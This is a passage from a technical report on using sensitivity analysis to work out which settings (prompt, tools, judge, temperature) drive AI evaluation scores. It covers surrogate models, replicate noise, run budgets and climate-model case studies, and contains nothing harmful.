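m(x) = μ + k(x)ᵀ (K + Λ)⁻¹ (y − μ)

v(x) = σ² − k(x)ᵀ (K + Λ)⁻¹ k(x)

The matrix K contains the covariances between the tested configurations, and k(x) contains their covariances with the new one. The diagonal matrix Λ contains the variance of the replicate noise in each run, which is zero for a deterministic simulator.

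An example with a single run shows how the formulas work. Suppose temperature is the only setting, μ is 66, σ² is 25 and θ is 0.3. A run at temperature 0.5 scores 72, six points above the mean. The correlation between temperatures 0.5 and 0.7 is exp(−0.2²/0.18) = 0.8. Without noise, the prediction at 0.7 is 66 + 0.8 × 6 = 70.8, with a variance of 25 × (1 − 0.8²) = 9, or a standard deviation of 3 points. The run provides almost no information about temperature 1.5, so the prediction there is about 66, with a standard deviation of about 5.

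If the replicate noise also has a standard deviation of 3 points, part of the six-point difference may be luck, so the prediction at 0.7 falls to 69.5 and its standard deviation rises to 3.6. Even at 0.5, where the evaluator observed a score of 72, the surrogate predicts 70.4.

The evaluator does not know σ², θ or the noise variance in advance, so software usually sets them to the values that make the observed scores most likely. Repeated runs at the same configuration give a more direct estimate of the noise. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), a study of methods for finding circuits inside language models, used 150 of its 572 runs to repeat configurations with different random seeds.

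The squared exponential covariance function assumes that f is extremely smooth, which Le Gratiet and colleagues warn can be unrealistic. Their own tests use a member of the Matérn family, which allows f to be rougher.

### Polynomial chaos expansions

A polynomial chaos expansion approximates the score by a sum of polynomials in the settings, each with its own coefficient:

f(X) ≈ Σ cⱼ Ψⱼ(X)

The analyst chooses polynomials that are orthonormal under the stated distribution of the settings, meaning that the product of two different polynomials averages zero and the square of each averages one. The variance of their weighted sum is then the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding the constant term. A setting's first-order index is the share of this variance that comes from polynomials containing only that setting, and its total index is the share from all polynomials containing it.

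The four-score example has an exact expansion. Let p be −1 for prompt A and +1 for prompt B, and let t be −1 without tools and +1 with them. Then

f = 66 + 4p + 5t + 3pt

The squared coefficients are 16, 25 and 9, which sum to the variance of 50. The prompt's first-order index is 16/50 = 0.32 and its total index is (16 + 9)/50 = 0.50, as before. For a numerical setting spread evenly over its range and rescaled to run from −1 to 1, the first two polynomials are the straight line √3x and the parabola √5(3x² − 1)/2.

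The number of coefficients grows quickly with the number of settings and the polynomial degree. Seven settings and polynomials up to degree three give 120 coefficients. Le Gratiet and colleagues recommend two to three runs per coefficient, or 240 to 360 runs in this case. Most coefficients are usually close to zero, so sparse methods that select only the important ones can work with fewer runs.

Noise inflates the squared coefficients even when the predictions look reasonable. If replicate noise has a variance of 9 and the analyst fits all 120 coefficients to 360 runs, each squared coefficient is too large by at least 0.025 on average. Across the 119 coefficients that count towards the variance, this adds about 3 points squared of spurious variance, or 6% of the variance in the four-score example. The polynomials also depend on the weights given to the settings. An evaluator who changes those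 weights can keep the fitted function but can no longer read the indices from the same coefficients.

### Ten runs per input

The best-known rule of thumb for Gaussian processes is ten runs per input, which would mean 70 runs for seven settings. It comes from the 2009 article *Choosing the Sample Size of a Computer Experiment* by Loeppky and colleagues. *Estimation of Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes using Gaussian Process Emulation* (2021) reports that Loeppky and colleagues found the rule reasonable for fewer than five inputs. *Design of Experiments for Screening* calls it the standard guideline and applies it to 20 inputs.

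*Comparison of Gaussian process modeling software* (2017) found that ten runs per input is often too few, with predictions only slightly better than those of a linear model. The shape of the function can matter more than the number of inputs. In tests by Le Gratiet and colleagues, a strongly curved function of three inputs needed about 100 runs for a Gaussian process and 60 for a polynomial expansion, whereas the rule gives 30. A function of 15 inputs, only a few of which mattered, needed no more than 100, although the rule gives 150. These functions were also deterministic, so an evaluator with noisy scores should treat 70 runs as a starting point and add more until Q² and the indices stop changing.

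### How surrogate error enters the indices

The indices are computed from the surrogate, so their accuracy depends on how well it approximates the evaluation. The simplest approach with a Gaussian process is to use its predicted mean m(x) in place of f, but Le Gratiet and colleagues warn that this can bias the indices and does not measure their error. The predicted mean tends to be smoother than f between tested configurations, so it can miss local effects and interactions.

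The alternative is to draw many complete functions from the fitted Gaussian process, each consistent with the observed scores, and calculate the indices for each one. If the prompt's total index is between 0.35 and 0.60 in 95% of the draws, that range is the uncertainty in the index due to the limited number of runs. *Calculations of Sobol indices for the Gaussian process metamodel* (Marrel, Iooss and colleagues, 2008) describes both approaches and obtains confidence intervals from the second. The intervals can still be too narrow, because analysts usually treat the estimated length scales as exact and because a covariance function that is too smooth makes every draw too smooth.

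The two-matrix calculation adds its own sampling error, but surrogate predictions take almost no compute, so the evaluator can add rows until this error is negligible. A report of surrogate-based indices should include an interval for each index, the number of runs, the type of surrogate, Q² on held-out runs and an estimate of the replicate noise.

### A surrogate that explains 80% of the variance

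The remaining 20% can come from replicate noise, which no surrogate could predict, or from errors in the surrogate, and the two have very different consequences. If the held-out scores have a variance of 50, the unexplained variance is 10.

| Noise variance, from repeated runs | Surrogate error | Largest total index a setting could have if the surrogate gives it zero |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 1/41 = 0.02 |
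| 2 | 8 | 8/48 = 0.17 |
| 0 | 10 | 10/50 = 0.20 |

The last column shows the worst case, in which the whole surrogate error involves that one setting. The error is measured against the variance of f, which excludes the noise. The evaluator could safely fix the setting only in the top row, even though Q² is 0.8 in all three rows.

In the four-score example, a surrogate without an interaction term, 66 + 4p + 5t, explains 41/50 = 82% of the variance. It predicts that prompt B adds eight points with or without tools, but the true gains are 14 and 2. Its indices, 0.39 for the prompt and 0.61 for the tools, add up to one, so they don't reveal the missing interaction. An evaluation with no interaction but a noise variance of 9 would produce the same Q² and the same indices. Only repeated runs or a surrogate that allows interactions could distinguish the two cases.

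Some analysts read 1 − Q², the share of variance the surrogate leaves unexplained, as the share caused by noise. Iooss, Ribatet and Marrel (2008), in *Global sensitivity analysis of stochastic computer models with joint metamodels*, call this a strong hypothesis because it assumes the surrogate has no error. They tested it on a function with one hidden input, which accounted for 24% of the variance through its interactions. A Gaussian process left 25% unexplained, close to the correct value, but a simple polynomial left 39%, so an analyst using the polynomial would have attributed its error to noise.

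### Pass or fail results and uneven noise

A standard Gaussian process assumes normally distributed noise. The noise in an average over many pass-or-fail items is close enough to normal, but its size depends on the score. In the GPQA-Diamond example, the standard deviation of 3 points at an average of 77% would fall to 1.5 points at 95%. To account for this, the evaluator can enter each run's noise variance in Λ, or model the log-odds of success, which also prevents predictions above 100%. With log-odds, the evaluator should convert the predictions back to percentages before calculating indices, because an interaction that appears on one scale can disappear on the other.

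Settings can also change the noise in ways that nobody can calculate beforehand. Iooss and colleagues handle this with a joint model, which consists of one surrogate for the mean score and another for its variance. The analyst fits the first, calculates the squared difference between each score and its prediction, and fits the second to those squared differences. The analyst then refits the first surrogate with less weight on the noisier runs, and repeats the process. If m(X) is the predicted mean and d(X) the predicted noise variance, then

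Var(Y) = Var(m(X)) + E[d(X)]

The analyst computes the settings' indices from m(X), and the total index of the noise is E[d(X)]/Var(Y). In the earlier example, where a high temperature spread the scores without changing their mean, m(X) would be constant, but d(X) would show that temperature controls the spread. However, the model cannot split the total index of the noise into shares for the noise's interactions with each setting.

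They applied the method to a simulation of strontium-90 spreading through groundwater at a Russian store for radioactive waste. It had 16 uncertain inputs and a randomly generated rock layer, whose shape was too complex to describe with a few numbers. The 300 runs took eight days. One input measures how strongly a layer binds strontium. Its first-order index was 14.0% with an ordinary surrogate and 3.7% with the joint model. The researchers attribute the difference to an interaction between this input and the random layer, which the ordinary surrogate included in the input's first-order index. The true values are unknown for this simulation, but the joint model also fitted the test function with the hidden input well.

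### Categories, broken parsing and thousands of prompts

Distances between judges have no meaning, but a Gaussian process needs only correlations between runs. The evaluator can compute the covariance between two runs from their numerical settings, then multiply it by a number ρ between 0 and 1 if the runs have different judges. If ρ is 0.9, a run with one judge is strong evidence about the score under another. If ρ is zero, the evaluator is in effect fitting a separate surrogate for each judge. A more flexible version gives every pair of judges its own correlation, which takes six numbers for four judges and 190 for twenty. Polynomial expansions can represent categories with contrasts, such as the −1 and +1 used for the prompts. *Slaying the Hydra* included the language model and the task among the inputs of its Gaussian process. But Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable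 and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, still list systems that mix different kinds of variables among the field's open challenges.

An abrupt change is harder to approximate. If a prompt makes the model put its answer where the grading software cannot find it, the score may fall from 70 to almost zero. A smooth surrogate will blur this drop and may also predict nearby configurations less accurately. The drop can also make Q² misleading. Suppose a tenth of the configurations score zero, and the others average 70 with a variance of 16. A surrogate that predicts only whether a configuration scores zero explains 97% of the variance, but it does not predict any of the differences between working configurations.

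The best remedy is probably to record parsing failures separately. The evaluator fits one surrogate to the share of answers that the software can read and another to the accuracy on those answers, then multiplies their predictions. The accuracy surrogate's Q² now measures how well it predicts differences between working configurations. If the location of the cliff is unknown, a treed Gaussian process can divide the space into regions and fit a separate surrogate in each.

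With thousands of possible prompts, even estimating a correlation for every pair is impractical. *Grammar-Guided Evolutionary Search for Discrete Prompt Optimisation* (2025) converts each prompt into a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and trains ten models to predict performance from it. The average of their predictions is the estimate, and their disagreement indicates its uncertainty. The study used this surrogate to search for better prompts, a task that needs less accuracy across all prompts than sensitivity analysis does. Embeddings also have hundreds of dimensions, and two prompts that differ only in a formatting instruction may have similar embeddings but very different scores.

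An evaluator could handle prompt wording more simply with the joint model. Iooss and colleagues generated a new rock layer shape for every run and counted its effect as noise, instead of trying to describe the shape. An evaluator could likewise draw a new wording for every run. The noise's total index would then include the effect of wording, and repeated runs with the same wording would show how much of it is ordinary replicate noise. This method can't predict the result for a particular prompt, but an evaluator doesn't need that to measure how much wording matters in general.

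### Whether to fit a surrogate at all

In *Pinpointing Pivot Points*, Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues (2026) argue against using surrogates for a closely related problem, multiverse analysis, in which researchers repeat a data analysis with every reasonable combination of choices, such as which outliers to remove. They think surrogates work in physics because the phenomena follow well-understood laws, while the effects of analysts' choices are often irregular. And once every combination has a result, a surrogate has nothing left to predict and can only add error.

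Their alternative, DECIDE, works directly from the results. It mainly measures a choice's importance by the total index before division by the total variance, calculated from the complete table as for the four scores. It can also look for choices that rarely matter but can do great damage, using other statistics such as the largest change that switching one choice causes anywhere in the table.

As evidence, they fitted linear regressions to two published multiverses, one of 210 analyses (adjusted R² of 0.82) and one of 1,728 (adjusted R² of 0.49). They also constructed an example with three choices, each with two options. The first two choices affect accuracy only in combination, and switching either one changes it by 5 points. The third changes it by 4 points on its own. DECIDE gives the first two an importance of 6.25 points squared and the third 4, but the regression and several measures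 based on random forests ranked the third choice highest.

This evidence counts only against the surrogates that Rewolinski and colleagues tested, which did not include Gaussian processes or polynomial chaos. Their regression had no interaction terms, so it could not have found the effect of the first two choices. A polynomial expansion with a term for every pair would reproduce all eight results, with coefficients of 2.5 and 2, whose squares are exactly 6.25 and 4. Rewolinski and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that analysts rarely know which interactions to include and that a surrogate flexible enough to match every result is a slower way to get DECIDE's answer. They are right when the table of results is complete and free of noise.

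In the larger multiverse, ignoring interactions seems to have been a bigger problem than using a surrogate. The choice of whether to take the logarithm of hurricane damage had almost no effect alone but ranked third on DECIDE's total measure. A random-forest method that includes interactions also ranked it third, while the regression ranked it last. When the researchers fixed one choice at a time and recalculated the importance of the others, the average rank correlation with the original order was 0.86 for DECIDE, 0.85 for the random-forest method and 0.69 for regression.

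Researchers also use surrogates outside physics, which weakens the argument about physical laws. Palar and colleagues describe surrogates for agent-based models of cities and epidemics, which follow behavioural rules instead of global equations. This use does not prove that the surrogates work well. An AI evaluation may be as irregular as a data analysis, and an evaluator can find out by checking Q² and the replicate noise.

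AI evaluations seldom have a complete, noise-free table, which is the stronger objection to applying their argument here. Even the earlier example of seven settings has 16,384 configurations. Noise also distorts the direct calculation. With replicate noise of 3 points, a two-valued setting with no effect would get an average importance of 4.5 points squared, more than the true value of 4 for the third choice in the constructed example. Rewolinski and colleagues acknowledge that running every combination may not be feasible and suggest estimating DECIDE scores from a designed subset.

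Liu, Althoff and Heer (2023), in *Approximation and Progressive Display of Multiverse Analyses*, tested how large a random subset needs to be. On five artificial multiverses and one real one, they needed about 20% of the combinations on average to estimate the sensitivities accurately and rank the important choices correctly. On the real multiverse of 2,977 analyses, a method that cycled through every option of every choice needed only 10%. But 20% of 16,384 combinations is almost 3,300 runs, roughly ten times as many as a degree-three polynomial expansion needs. Their sensitivity measure compares the distribution of results under each option, so it would miss the first two choices in the constructed example, whose options all produce the same distribution.

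Sometimes an evaluator has only old results and cannot run anything new. *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (Vannucci, 2026) fits a surrogate to such data. To estimate a setting's first-order index, the method fixes that setting at one value, averages the surrogate's predictions over the observed values of the other settings, and repeats this for about 100 values. The estimate is the variance of these averages divided by the variance of all predictions. Vannucci proves that it converges to the correct value if the settings are independent and the surrogate converges to the true function.

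The choice of surrogate made a large difference in her tests with 1,000 training points. On a standard function whose two main inputs have indices of 0.31 and 0.44, neural networks gave 0.32 and 0.46, while random forests gave 0.43 and 0.38, which reverses the order. This supports the warning from Rewolinski and colleagues about random forests, but not their broader case against surrogates. The method does not estimate total indices, so it cannot show that a setting can safely be held constant. The settings in published evaluation records are also rarely independent. If developers almost always pair prompt B with tools, the surrogate has to predict scores for prompt B without tools from very few examples or none.

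## Numerical tests of accuracy, noise and the number of runs needed

Nobody knows the true sensitivity indices of an AI evaluation, so an evaluator cannot check an estimate against them. Researchers instead test sensitivity analysis methods on mathematical functions whose indices they can calculate, or run several methods on the same simulator and compare the results. Most of these tests use deterministic functions, so their results are an upper limit on the accuracy an evaluator can expect with noisy scores.

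### Eight formulas for the total index

Jansen's formula is one of several that estimate total indices from matrices of runs. Earlier comparisons mostly used a few standard functions, often with eight inputs or fewer, so the formula that performed best could depend on the functions chosen. *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* drew the test conditions at random. Each trial used a new function in which each input's effect had one of ten shapes, such as a straight line, a wave or a sudden jump, with interactions added between pairs and triples of inputs. The number of inputs ranged from 3 to 100 and the number of runs from 10 to 1,000. The input distributions, sampling method and measure of success also varied.

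Jansen's formula and one by Janon and Monod were among the most accurate of the eight formulas, for ranking inputs and for estimating values. A formula by Razavi and Gupta also ranked inputs well, and one by Azzini and Rosati also estimated values well. The other four were considerably less accurate. This supports using Jansen's formula by default, but even the best formula can be inaccurate when runs are scarce. With 100 inputs and 1,000 runs, it has only nine complete rows to average over.

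### How PAWN depends on the analyst's choices

Puy, Lo Piano and Saltelli (2019), in *A sensitivity analysis of the PAWN sensitivity index*, varied the number of intervals, the summary statistic, the number of runs (200 to 2,000) and the random subsample used as the reference distribution. For comparison, they computed total indices with different formulas and numbers of runs. They used four functions whose skewed outputs should favour PAWN.

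The main measure was the overlap between the distributions of estimates for two inputs. It runs from zero, where the inputs can be told apart whatever choices the analyst makes, to 100%, where the two distributions overlap completely. One test function has 20 inputs, of which ten have no real influence and six act mainly through interactions. PAWN's estimates for those six overlapped by 75% to 95% with its estimates for the ten without influence, whereas the overlap for the total index was 4% or less. PAWN's overlap was still 35% to 90% with at least 2,500 runs, at least 15 intervals and a summary statistic other than the maximum.

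On a function with two inputs, the PAWN estimates for the two inputs overlapped by 29% and the total-index estimates by 55%. This difference is not evidence in favour of PAWN, because both inputs have a true total index of 0.546, so their total-index estimates should overlap.

Even with many runs, PAWN and delta can miss a setting that affects scores only through interactions. Suppose an evaluation scores 80 when the prompt and the judge use the same answer format and 60 when they don't, with two equally likely formats for each. Whichever format the prompt uses, half of the scores are 80 and half are 60, so the prompt's PAWN index and delta are zero, although its total index is 1. Puy and colleagues still see a use for PAWN when outputs have long tails, but an evaluator should not rely on it to decide which settings can safely be held constant.

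### Agreement on rankings and on values

Two methods can rank inputs in the same order and still disagree about how much each one matters. *An Adjusted Ersatz Discrepancy for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (Lo Piano, Lachi and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of agreement on 512 randomly generated functions with 3 to 15 inputs and 40 to 1,600 runs. All the methods used the same ordinary sample. One was the paper's own method, the adjusted ersatz, which lays a grid over the scatterplot of the output against one input, fills in the cells that are probably empty by chance, and counts those still empty.

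| Method | Agreement with the total-index ranking | Average distance from the total index | Unimportant inputs flagged | Important inputs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial chaos | 0.98 | 0.011 | 2% | 8% |
| Shapley effects from the same polynomial | 0.98 | 0.012 | 2% | 10% |
| PAWN (maximum) | 0.95 | 0.146 | 100% | 0% |
| Adjusted ersatz | 0.92 | 0.064 | 23% | 7% |

The first column is a correlation that gives most weight to the top of the ranking. In the last two columns, an input counts as important if its total index exceeds 0.05, and a method flags it as important if the method's own estimate exceeds 0.05. PAWN ranked the inputs nearly as well as the polynomial, but it flagged every unimportant input as important. This version of PAWN takes the largest of ten distances, which increases its upward bias for irrelevant inputs. PAWN and the adjusted ersatz also measure something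 other than the total index, so their differences from it are not purely errors.

The polynomial did worst on a product of eight V-shaped functions, whose sharp corners are hard for a smooth curve to fit. Every input had a true total index of 0.278, and the estimates from 512 runs were off by 0.130 on average. The polynomial's ranking agreement fell below 0.8 on at least a tenth of the random functions.

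*Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings* (Newman, Naha and colleagues, 2025) applies seven methods, including Sobol indices, Morris screening and random forests, to three environmental simulators with 6 to 13 inputs. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.80, 0.89 and 0.83 for the three outputs highlighted in the paper. These values are high, but about half of the second simulator's inputs had almost no influence, and methods can agree more easily on which inputs are unimportant than on the order of the important ones.

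The values differed more. For dissolved phosphorus in a river, the total indices, rescaled to sum to one, were 0.54 for the groundwater time constant and 0.14 for the phosphorus concentration in groundwater. Linear regression gave 0.25 for both. With results like these, an evaluator with money to control only one setting could use the total indices to choose between the two, but not the regression.

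### Rankings settle before values do

Sarrazin, Pianosi and Wagener (2016), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis of environmental models*, distinguish three kinds of convergence. Screening has converged when the division into influential and non-influential inputs stops changing, ranking when the order of the inputs stops changing, and the sensitivity indices when their values stop changing. They applied three methods to three hydrological models and found that screening and ranking can converge well before the index values. The number of runs needed varied by case, and they advise against a universal rule for choosing it.

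Earlier studies they review show the same pattern. In one, Sobol indices needed 12,000 rows per matrix to give stable values but fewer than 2,000 to rank the most important inputs. In another, 25 Morris paths were enough for screening but not for ranking. Stable values took 8,192 rows (about 164,000 runs) in a study with 18 inputs and 3,000 rows (about 21,000 runs) in a study with five.

More recent work gives similar results. When Newman and colleagues increased the number of input combinations from 3,000 to 10,000, rankings barely changed for the simulator with six inputs but changed for some outputs of the two larger ones. In *Time-varying sensitivity analysis for mixing in chaotic flows*, Feistner, Ziliotto and colleagues (2025) studied how pumping patterns mix fluids underground. On a model with four inputs, Morris screening needed at most a quarter of the samples that total indices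 needed for the same relative error. On a model with 16 inputs, ten Morris paths (170 runs) identified the influential group but not the order of the inputs within it. They estimate that stable values would take 48 paths, or 816 runs.

Rankings also changed repeatedly early in the simulations, when the output hardly varied. Indices are shares of the variance, so one input always ranks first, even when the total variance is trivial. An evaluator should therefore report the variance in score points alongside the shares.

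### Using the bootstrap to test a ranking

An evaluator can check for convergence without new runs by using the bootstrap, which means drawing a new sample of the same size from the existing one, with replacement, and recalculating the indices. The evaluator should draw whole rows for the two-matrix design, keeping each row's runs together, and whole paths for Morris screening. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the values for each index gives its 95% bootstrap interval.

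Sarrazin and colleagues consider the values converged when the widest interval is narrower than 0.05. For rankings, they compare pairs of resamples j and k with

ρ = Σᵢ |Rᵢʲ − Rᵢᵏ| wᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

where Rᵢʲ is the rank of input i in resample j, and wᵢ is the square of the larger of its two index values. This is the average change in rank, weighted towards important inputs. Suppose four settings have indices of 0.60, 0.50, 0.02 and 0.01 in one resample. If the last two swap values in the next resample, ρ is only 0.001. If the first two swap instead, it is about 1. An evaluator can ignore the first kind of instability but not the second.

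In the four-score example, the prompt has a total index of 0.50 and the tools have one of 0.68. If they behaved the same way in a larger evaluation without noise, estimates from 100 rows would rank them in the wrong order about one time in ten. A typical bootstrap would show this uncertainty, because the order would also flip in about a tenth of the resamples. With 1,000 rows, the order would almost never be wrong, but the interval for the prompt's index would still be about 0.1 wide. Halving that width would take four times as many rows.

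In the fire-spread study by Chen and Li, delta's 95% intervals for air temperature (0.102 to 0.117) and fuel age (0.093 to 0.108) overlap, so the order of these two inputs is uncertain. PAWN's intervals for humidity (0.58 to 0.63) and wind speed (0.48 to 0.52) do not overlap, so sampling error is unlikely to explain why humidity ranked first under PAWN. The total index of wind speed had an interval of 0.87 to 0.97, which is twice as wide as the 0.05 limit, but its rank was secure.

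The order of two settings can be stable even when their intervals overlap, because the estimates come from the same runs and may rise and fall together. Counting how often one setting outranks the other across the resamples is a better test of their order. However, the bootstrap resamples only configurations that the evaluator has already run, so ten Morris paths that all miss a rare, large effect will produce narrow intervals around the wrong answer.

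### What replicate noise does to the indices

Suppose that each run in the four-score example draws 200 fresh items from a large bank. If the true accuracy of a configuration is p, its score in percentage points has a sampling variance of 10,000 × p(1 − p)/200. This comes to 12 at an accuracy of 60% and 8.6 at 78%, and averages about 11 over the four configurations. The variance of the scores rises from 50 to 61, and the indices change as follows:

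| | No noise | 200 fresh items per run |
|---|---|---|
| First-order index, prompt | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| First-order index, tools | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Total index, prompt | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Total index, tools | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Total index, a setting with no effect | 0 | 0.18 |

The first-order indices fall because the noise increases the total variance but averages out of the variance between prompts or tool settings. The total indices rise because Jansen's formula squares the difference between two runs, and each run has its own noise. The noise adds 11 to the prompt's total effect, raising it from 25 to 36. The gap between the prompt's two indices, normally a sign of interaction, widens from 0.18 to 0.33, although the interaction has not changed.

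Noise adds the same 11 points squared to every setting, so with enough rows the ranking doesn't change. With only 100 rows, noise raises the chance of ranking the prompt above the tools from about one in ten to one in seven. Noise affects screening more, because many environmental modellers treat an input as negligible if its total index is below 0.01, and here a setting that has no effect gets a total index of 0.18.

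Using the same 200 items in every run removes much of this noise, because an unusually hard set of items lowers both scores in a comparison and its effect largely cancels out. The remaining noise comes from variation in how the model answers the same item. If the model gives its usual result on each item 95% of the time, the noise variance falls from 11 to 2.4, and the useless setting's total index falls to about 0.05. However, the indices now describe those 200 items, and another set could give different indices if tools help only with certain kinds of question. An evaluator who has stored the result for each item can check this by resampling the items as well as the rows.

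Simulation modellers can also give both runs in a comparison the same random seed. This probably helps less with a language model, because a new prompt changes the token probabilities. Once the two responses differ by one token, the rest of the text can diverge even if the random numbers match.

The third remedy is to measure the noise and subtract it. In the example, this returns the prompt's total index to (36 − 11)/(61 − 11) = 0.50. For fresh items with independent pass-or-fail results, the evaluator can calculate the noise from the formula above. Repeated runs are safer for agents, because a server fault can make many items fail together. Running fifty configurations twice each would measure the noise variance to within about 20%, or 2.2 points squared, which leaves an uncertainty of about 0.04 in a corrected total index.

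Subtraction removes the bias but not the scatter. With 1,000 rows and a noise variance of 11, the useless setting's corrected index would still have a standard error of 0.01, as large as the usual screening threshold, even if the evaluator knew the noise variance exactly. With shared items and a noise variance of 2.4, the standard error would be 0.002.

### New configurations or more repeats

Each repeated run uses money that could have paid for a new configuration. *Regularizing nested Monte Carlo Sobol' index estimators to balance the trade-off* (2022) calls this a trade-off between explorations and repetitions, following a 2021 article by Mazo.

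A hypothetical evaluation has a budget of 1,000 runs and many configurations, whose true scores have the same distribution as in the four-score example. The evaluator averages the repeats of each configuration and calculates the variance of the averages, which should be 50.

| Repeats per configuration | Configurations | Bias from noise | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | +11 | 2.3 |
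| 2 | 500 | +5.5 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 100 | +1.1 | 5.7 |

Ten repeats almost eliminate the bias but leave too few configurations to estimate the variance well. Two repeats are better because the differences within the pairs measure the noise. Subtracting that noise removes the bias and leaves a standard error of about 2.9. Averaging many repeats makes more sense when the evaluator needs an accurate score for one particular configuration.

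### A budget for ten settings

The cost of a run depends on the model, the number of items and how long the model works on each one. At an illustrative price of 100 dollars a run, an evaluator with ten settings could choose among these designs:

| Design | Runs | Cost in dollars | What it provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two matrices, 1,000 rows each | 12,000 | 1,200,000 | First-order and total indices |
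| One ordinary random sample | 1,000 | 100,000 | First-order indices |
| Morris screening, 20 paths | 220 | 22,000 | A ranking and a rough screening |
| Surrogate, ten runs per setting | 100 | 10,000 | Both indices, if the surrogate is accurate |

The design that needs the most runs assumes the least about f, but even 12,000 runs may not give precise values. In the four-score example, 1,000 rows left an interval of about 0.1 for the prompt. Lo Piano and colleagues used 28,672 evaluations to analyse five choices in their own method. Their ranking and screening met the convergence criteria of Sarrazin and colleagues, but some intervals were still up to 0.18 wide.

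Morris screening costs less than a fiftieth as much, and should separate a few dominant settings from the rest if their effects are well above the noise. Even if it is used first to shorten the list and eliminates five of the ten settings, a two-matrix design for the other five still takes 7,000 runs, or 700,000 dollars.

The surrogate is the cheapest and riskiest option. A quadratic polynomial in ten numerical settings has 66 coefficients, so 100 runs provide fewer than two per coefficient and leave none for testing the predictions. The tests by Lo Piano and colleagues suggest that about 500 runs, or 50,000 dollars, is a more realistic budget for a reasonably smooth function. Fifty repeated runs would add 5,000 dollars.

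An evaluator can also test more configurations on the same budget by using fewer items per run. If the cost is proportional to the number of items, using 100 fresh items per run instead of 200 allows 2,000 configurations instead of 1,000, but it doubles the noise variance to 22. In the previous example, the standard error of the variance after subtracting the noise would fall only from 2.3 to 2.1. This small gain depends on an accurate estimate of the noise, since the amount to subtract is now almost half as large as the variance the evaluator wants to measure.

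## What these methods did for climate, hydrology and nuclear models

Governments rely on simulators to set climate policy, manage rivers and license reactors, and researchers have applied sensitivity analysis to all three kinds. It is hard to tell how much this added to the credibility of the results, because modellers also compare their simulators with measurements, and in the nuclear industry a regulator reviews the work.

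### Aerosols and the brightness of clouds

Cloud droplets form on tiny airborne particles called aerosols. Pollution adds particles, so clouds contain more droplets and reflect more sunlight. This has offset part of the warming from greenhouse gases, but how much is uncertain. Climate scientists express such effects as radiative forcing, a change in the Earth's energy balance measured in watts per square metre. *Large contribution of natural aerosols to uncertainty in indirect forcing* (Carslaw, Lee and colleagues, 2013) gives the forcing from carbon dioxide as 1.7 ± 0.2. Earlier estimates for the effect of aerosols on clouds ranged from −0.4 to −1.8.

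To find out which assumptions caused this uncertainty, the researchers used a perturbed-parameter ensemble, a set of runs of one simulator with different values for its uncertain parameters. *The magnitude and causes of uncertainty in global model simulations* (Lee, Pringle and colleagues, 2013) describes how six aerosol modellers and a statistician agreed on a range for each parameter that was very likely to include the true value. They tested ways of eliciting these judgements on questions with known answers, such as the distance from Leeds to London. They began with 37 parameters and dropped nine after a preliminary analysis.

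Each run took about 22 hours on 32 processor cores, so a two-matrix design with 1,000 rows would have taken about 77 years on those cores. The researchers instead did 168 runs, six per parameter, and fitted a Gaussian process to the particle concentration in every grid cell for every month. They used another 84 runs to test the predictions. They also imposed the same recorded weather on every run, because differences in weather would have added variation that they could not attribute to any parameter. An evaluator who uses the same items in every run similarly removes one source of noise.

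Carslaw and colleagues ran the 168 combinations with the emissions of 1750 and again with those of 2000, and calculated the forcing from the difference. The average forcing was −1.16 W/m², with a 95% interval from −1.6 to −0.7. Natural emissions, such as sulphur from volcanoes and marine organisms, accounted for 45% of the variance, and emissions from human activity for 34%. Interactions generally accounted for less than 10%, so the importance of natural emissions did not depend much on the values of the other parameters.

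Natural emissions matter, even though nearly all of them were the same in both halves of each pair of runs, because they determine how clean the air was before industry. Extra particles brighten clouds much more in clean air than in polluted air. In the simulated conditions off the coast of Chile, cloud brightness was about 15 times more sensitive to particles in 1750 than in 2000. Several other parameters strongly affected present-day particle concentrations but had little effect on the forcing, partly because their effects on the two periods cancelled out.

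An evaluator who wants to know which of two AI models is better should therefore analyse the difference between their scores. If a lenient judge adds five points to both scores, the choice of judge may have a large sensitivity index for each score but an index of zero for the difference. The choice of baseline also matters. In the climate study's test for June, changing the baseline from 1750 to 1850 raised the share of variance due to human emissions from 38% to 46%.

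### From a ranking to a narrower range

In *Climate change scientists must turn their attention to clean skies*, a University of Leeds press release about the study, Carslaw said that ranking the causes provided "a clear path" to reducing the uncertainty. That has proved difficult. Lee, Reddington and Carslaw (2016) point out in *On the relationship between aerosol model uncertainty and radiative forcing uncertainty* that nobody can measure historical forcing directly. Scientists can measure aerosol concentrations, but Carslaw, Lee and Reddington (2016) report in a conference abstract, *The relationship between aerosol model uncertainty and radiative forcing uncertainty*, that even a close match to measured concentrations reduces the uncertainty in the forcing relatively little.

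Regayre, Deaconu and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying climate model structural inconsistencies allows for tight constraint*, got further by combining sensitivity analysis with many more observations. They varied 37 parameters in a newer model, fitted Gaussian processes to 221 runs and used them to predict the model's results for a million parameter combinations. The 90% interval for total aerosol forcing ran from −1.8 to 0.9. Only about ten parameters had much influence on the forcing. The sensitivity analysis also showed which measurable cloud properties depended on the same parameters, and therefore which satellite observations might help narrow the interval.

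The researchers compared the million combinations with 450 observed quantities and found that some of the quantities conflicted. In the North Atlantic, combinations that matched the observed number of cloud droplets did not match the observed amount of liquid water in the clouds. If no parameter values can match both, the model's equations or the observations must contain an error. The researchers kept the 225 quantities that were consistent with the droplet numbers, then selected the set of these that most narrowed the forcing interval. The interval shrank to about −1.3 to −0.1, less than half its original width.

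This is a substantial improvement, but Regayre and colleagues chose the observations partly because they gave a narrow interval. An evaluator who discarded half the items in a benchmark because their results didn't match the rest would have to justify doing so. In the researchers' favour, starting with all 225 quantities and removing them one at a time gave a similar interval, and separate estimates from the Earth's energy balance agree closely with it. The researchers also acknowledge that a model with fewer errors might give a different central estimate.

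Their sensitivity analysis ranked the speed of rising air inside clouds among the main causes of uncertainty. The 2013 study had not varied this speed, so it could not show how much the speed mattered. Similarly, an evaluation with a single judge cannot produce a sensitivity index for the choice of judge.

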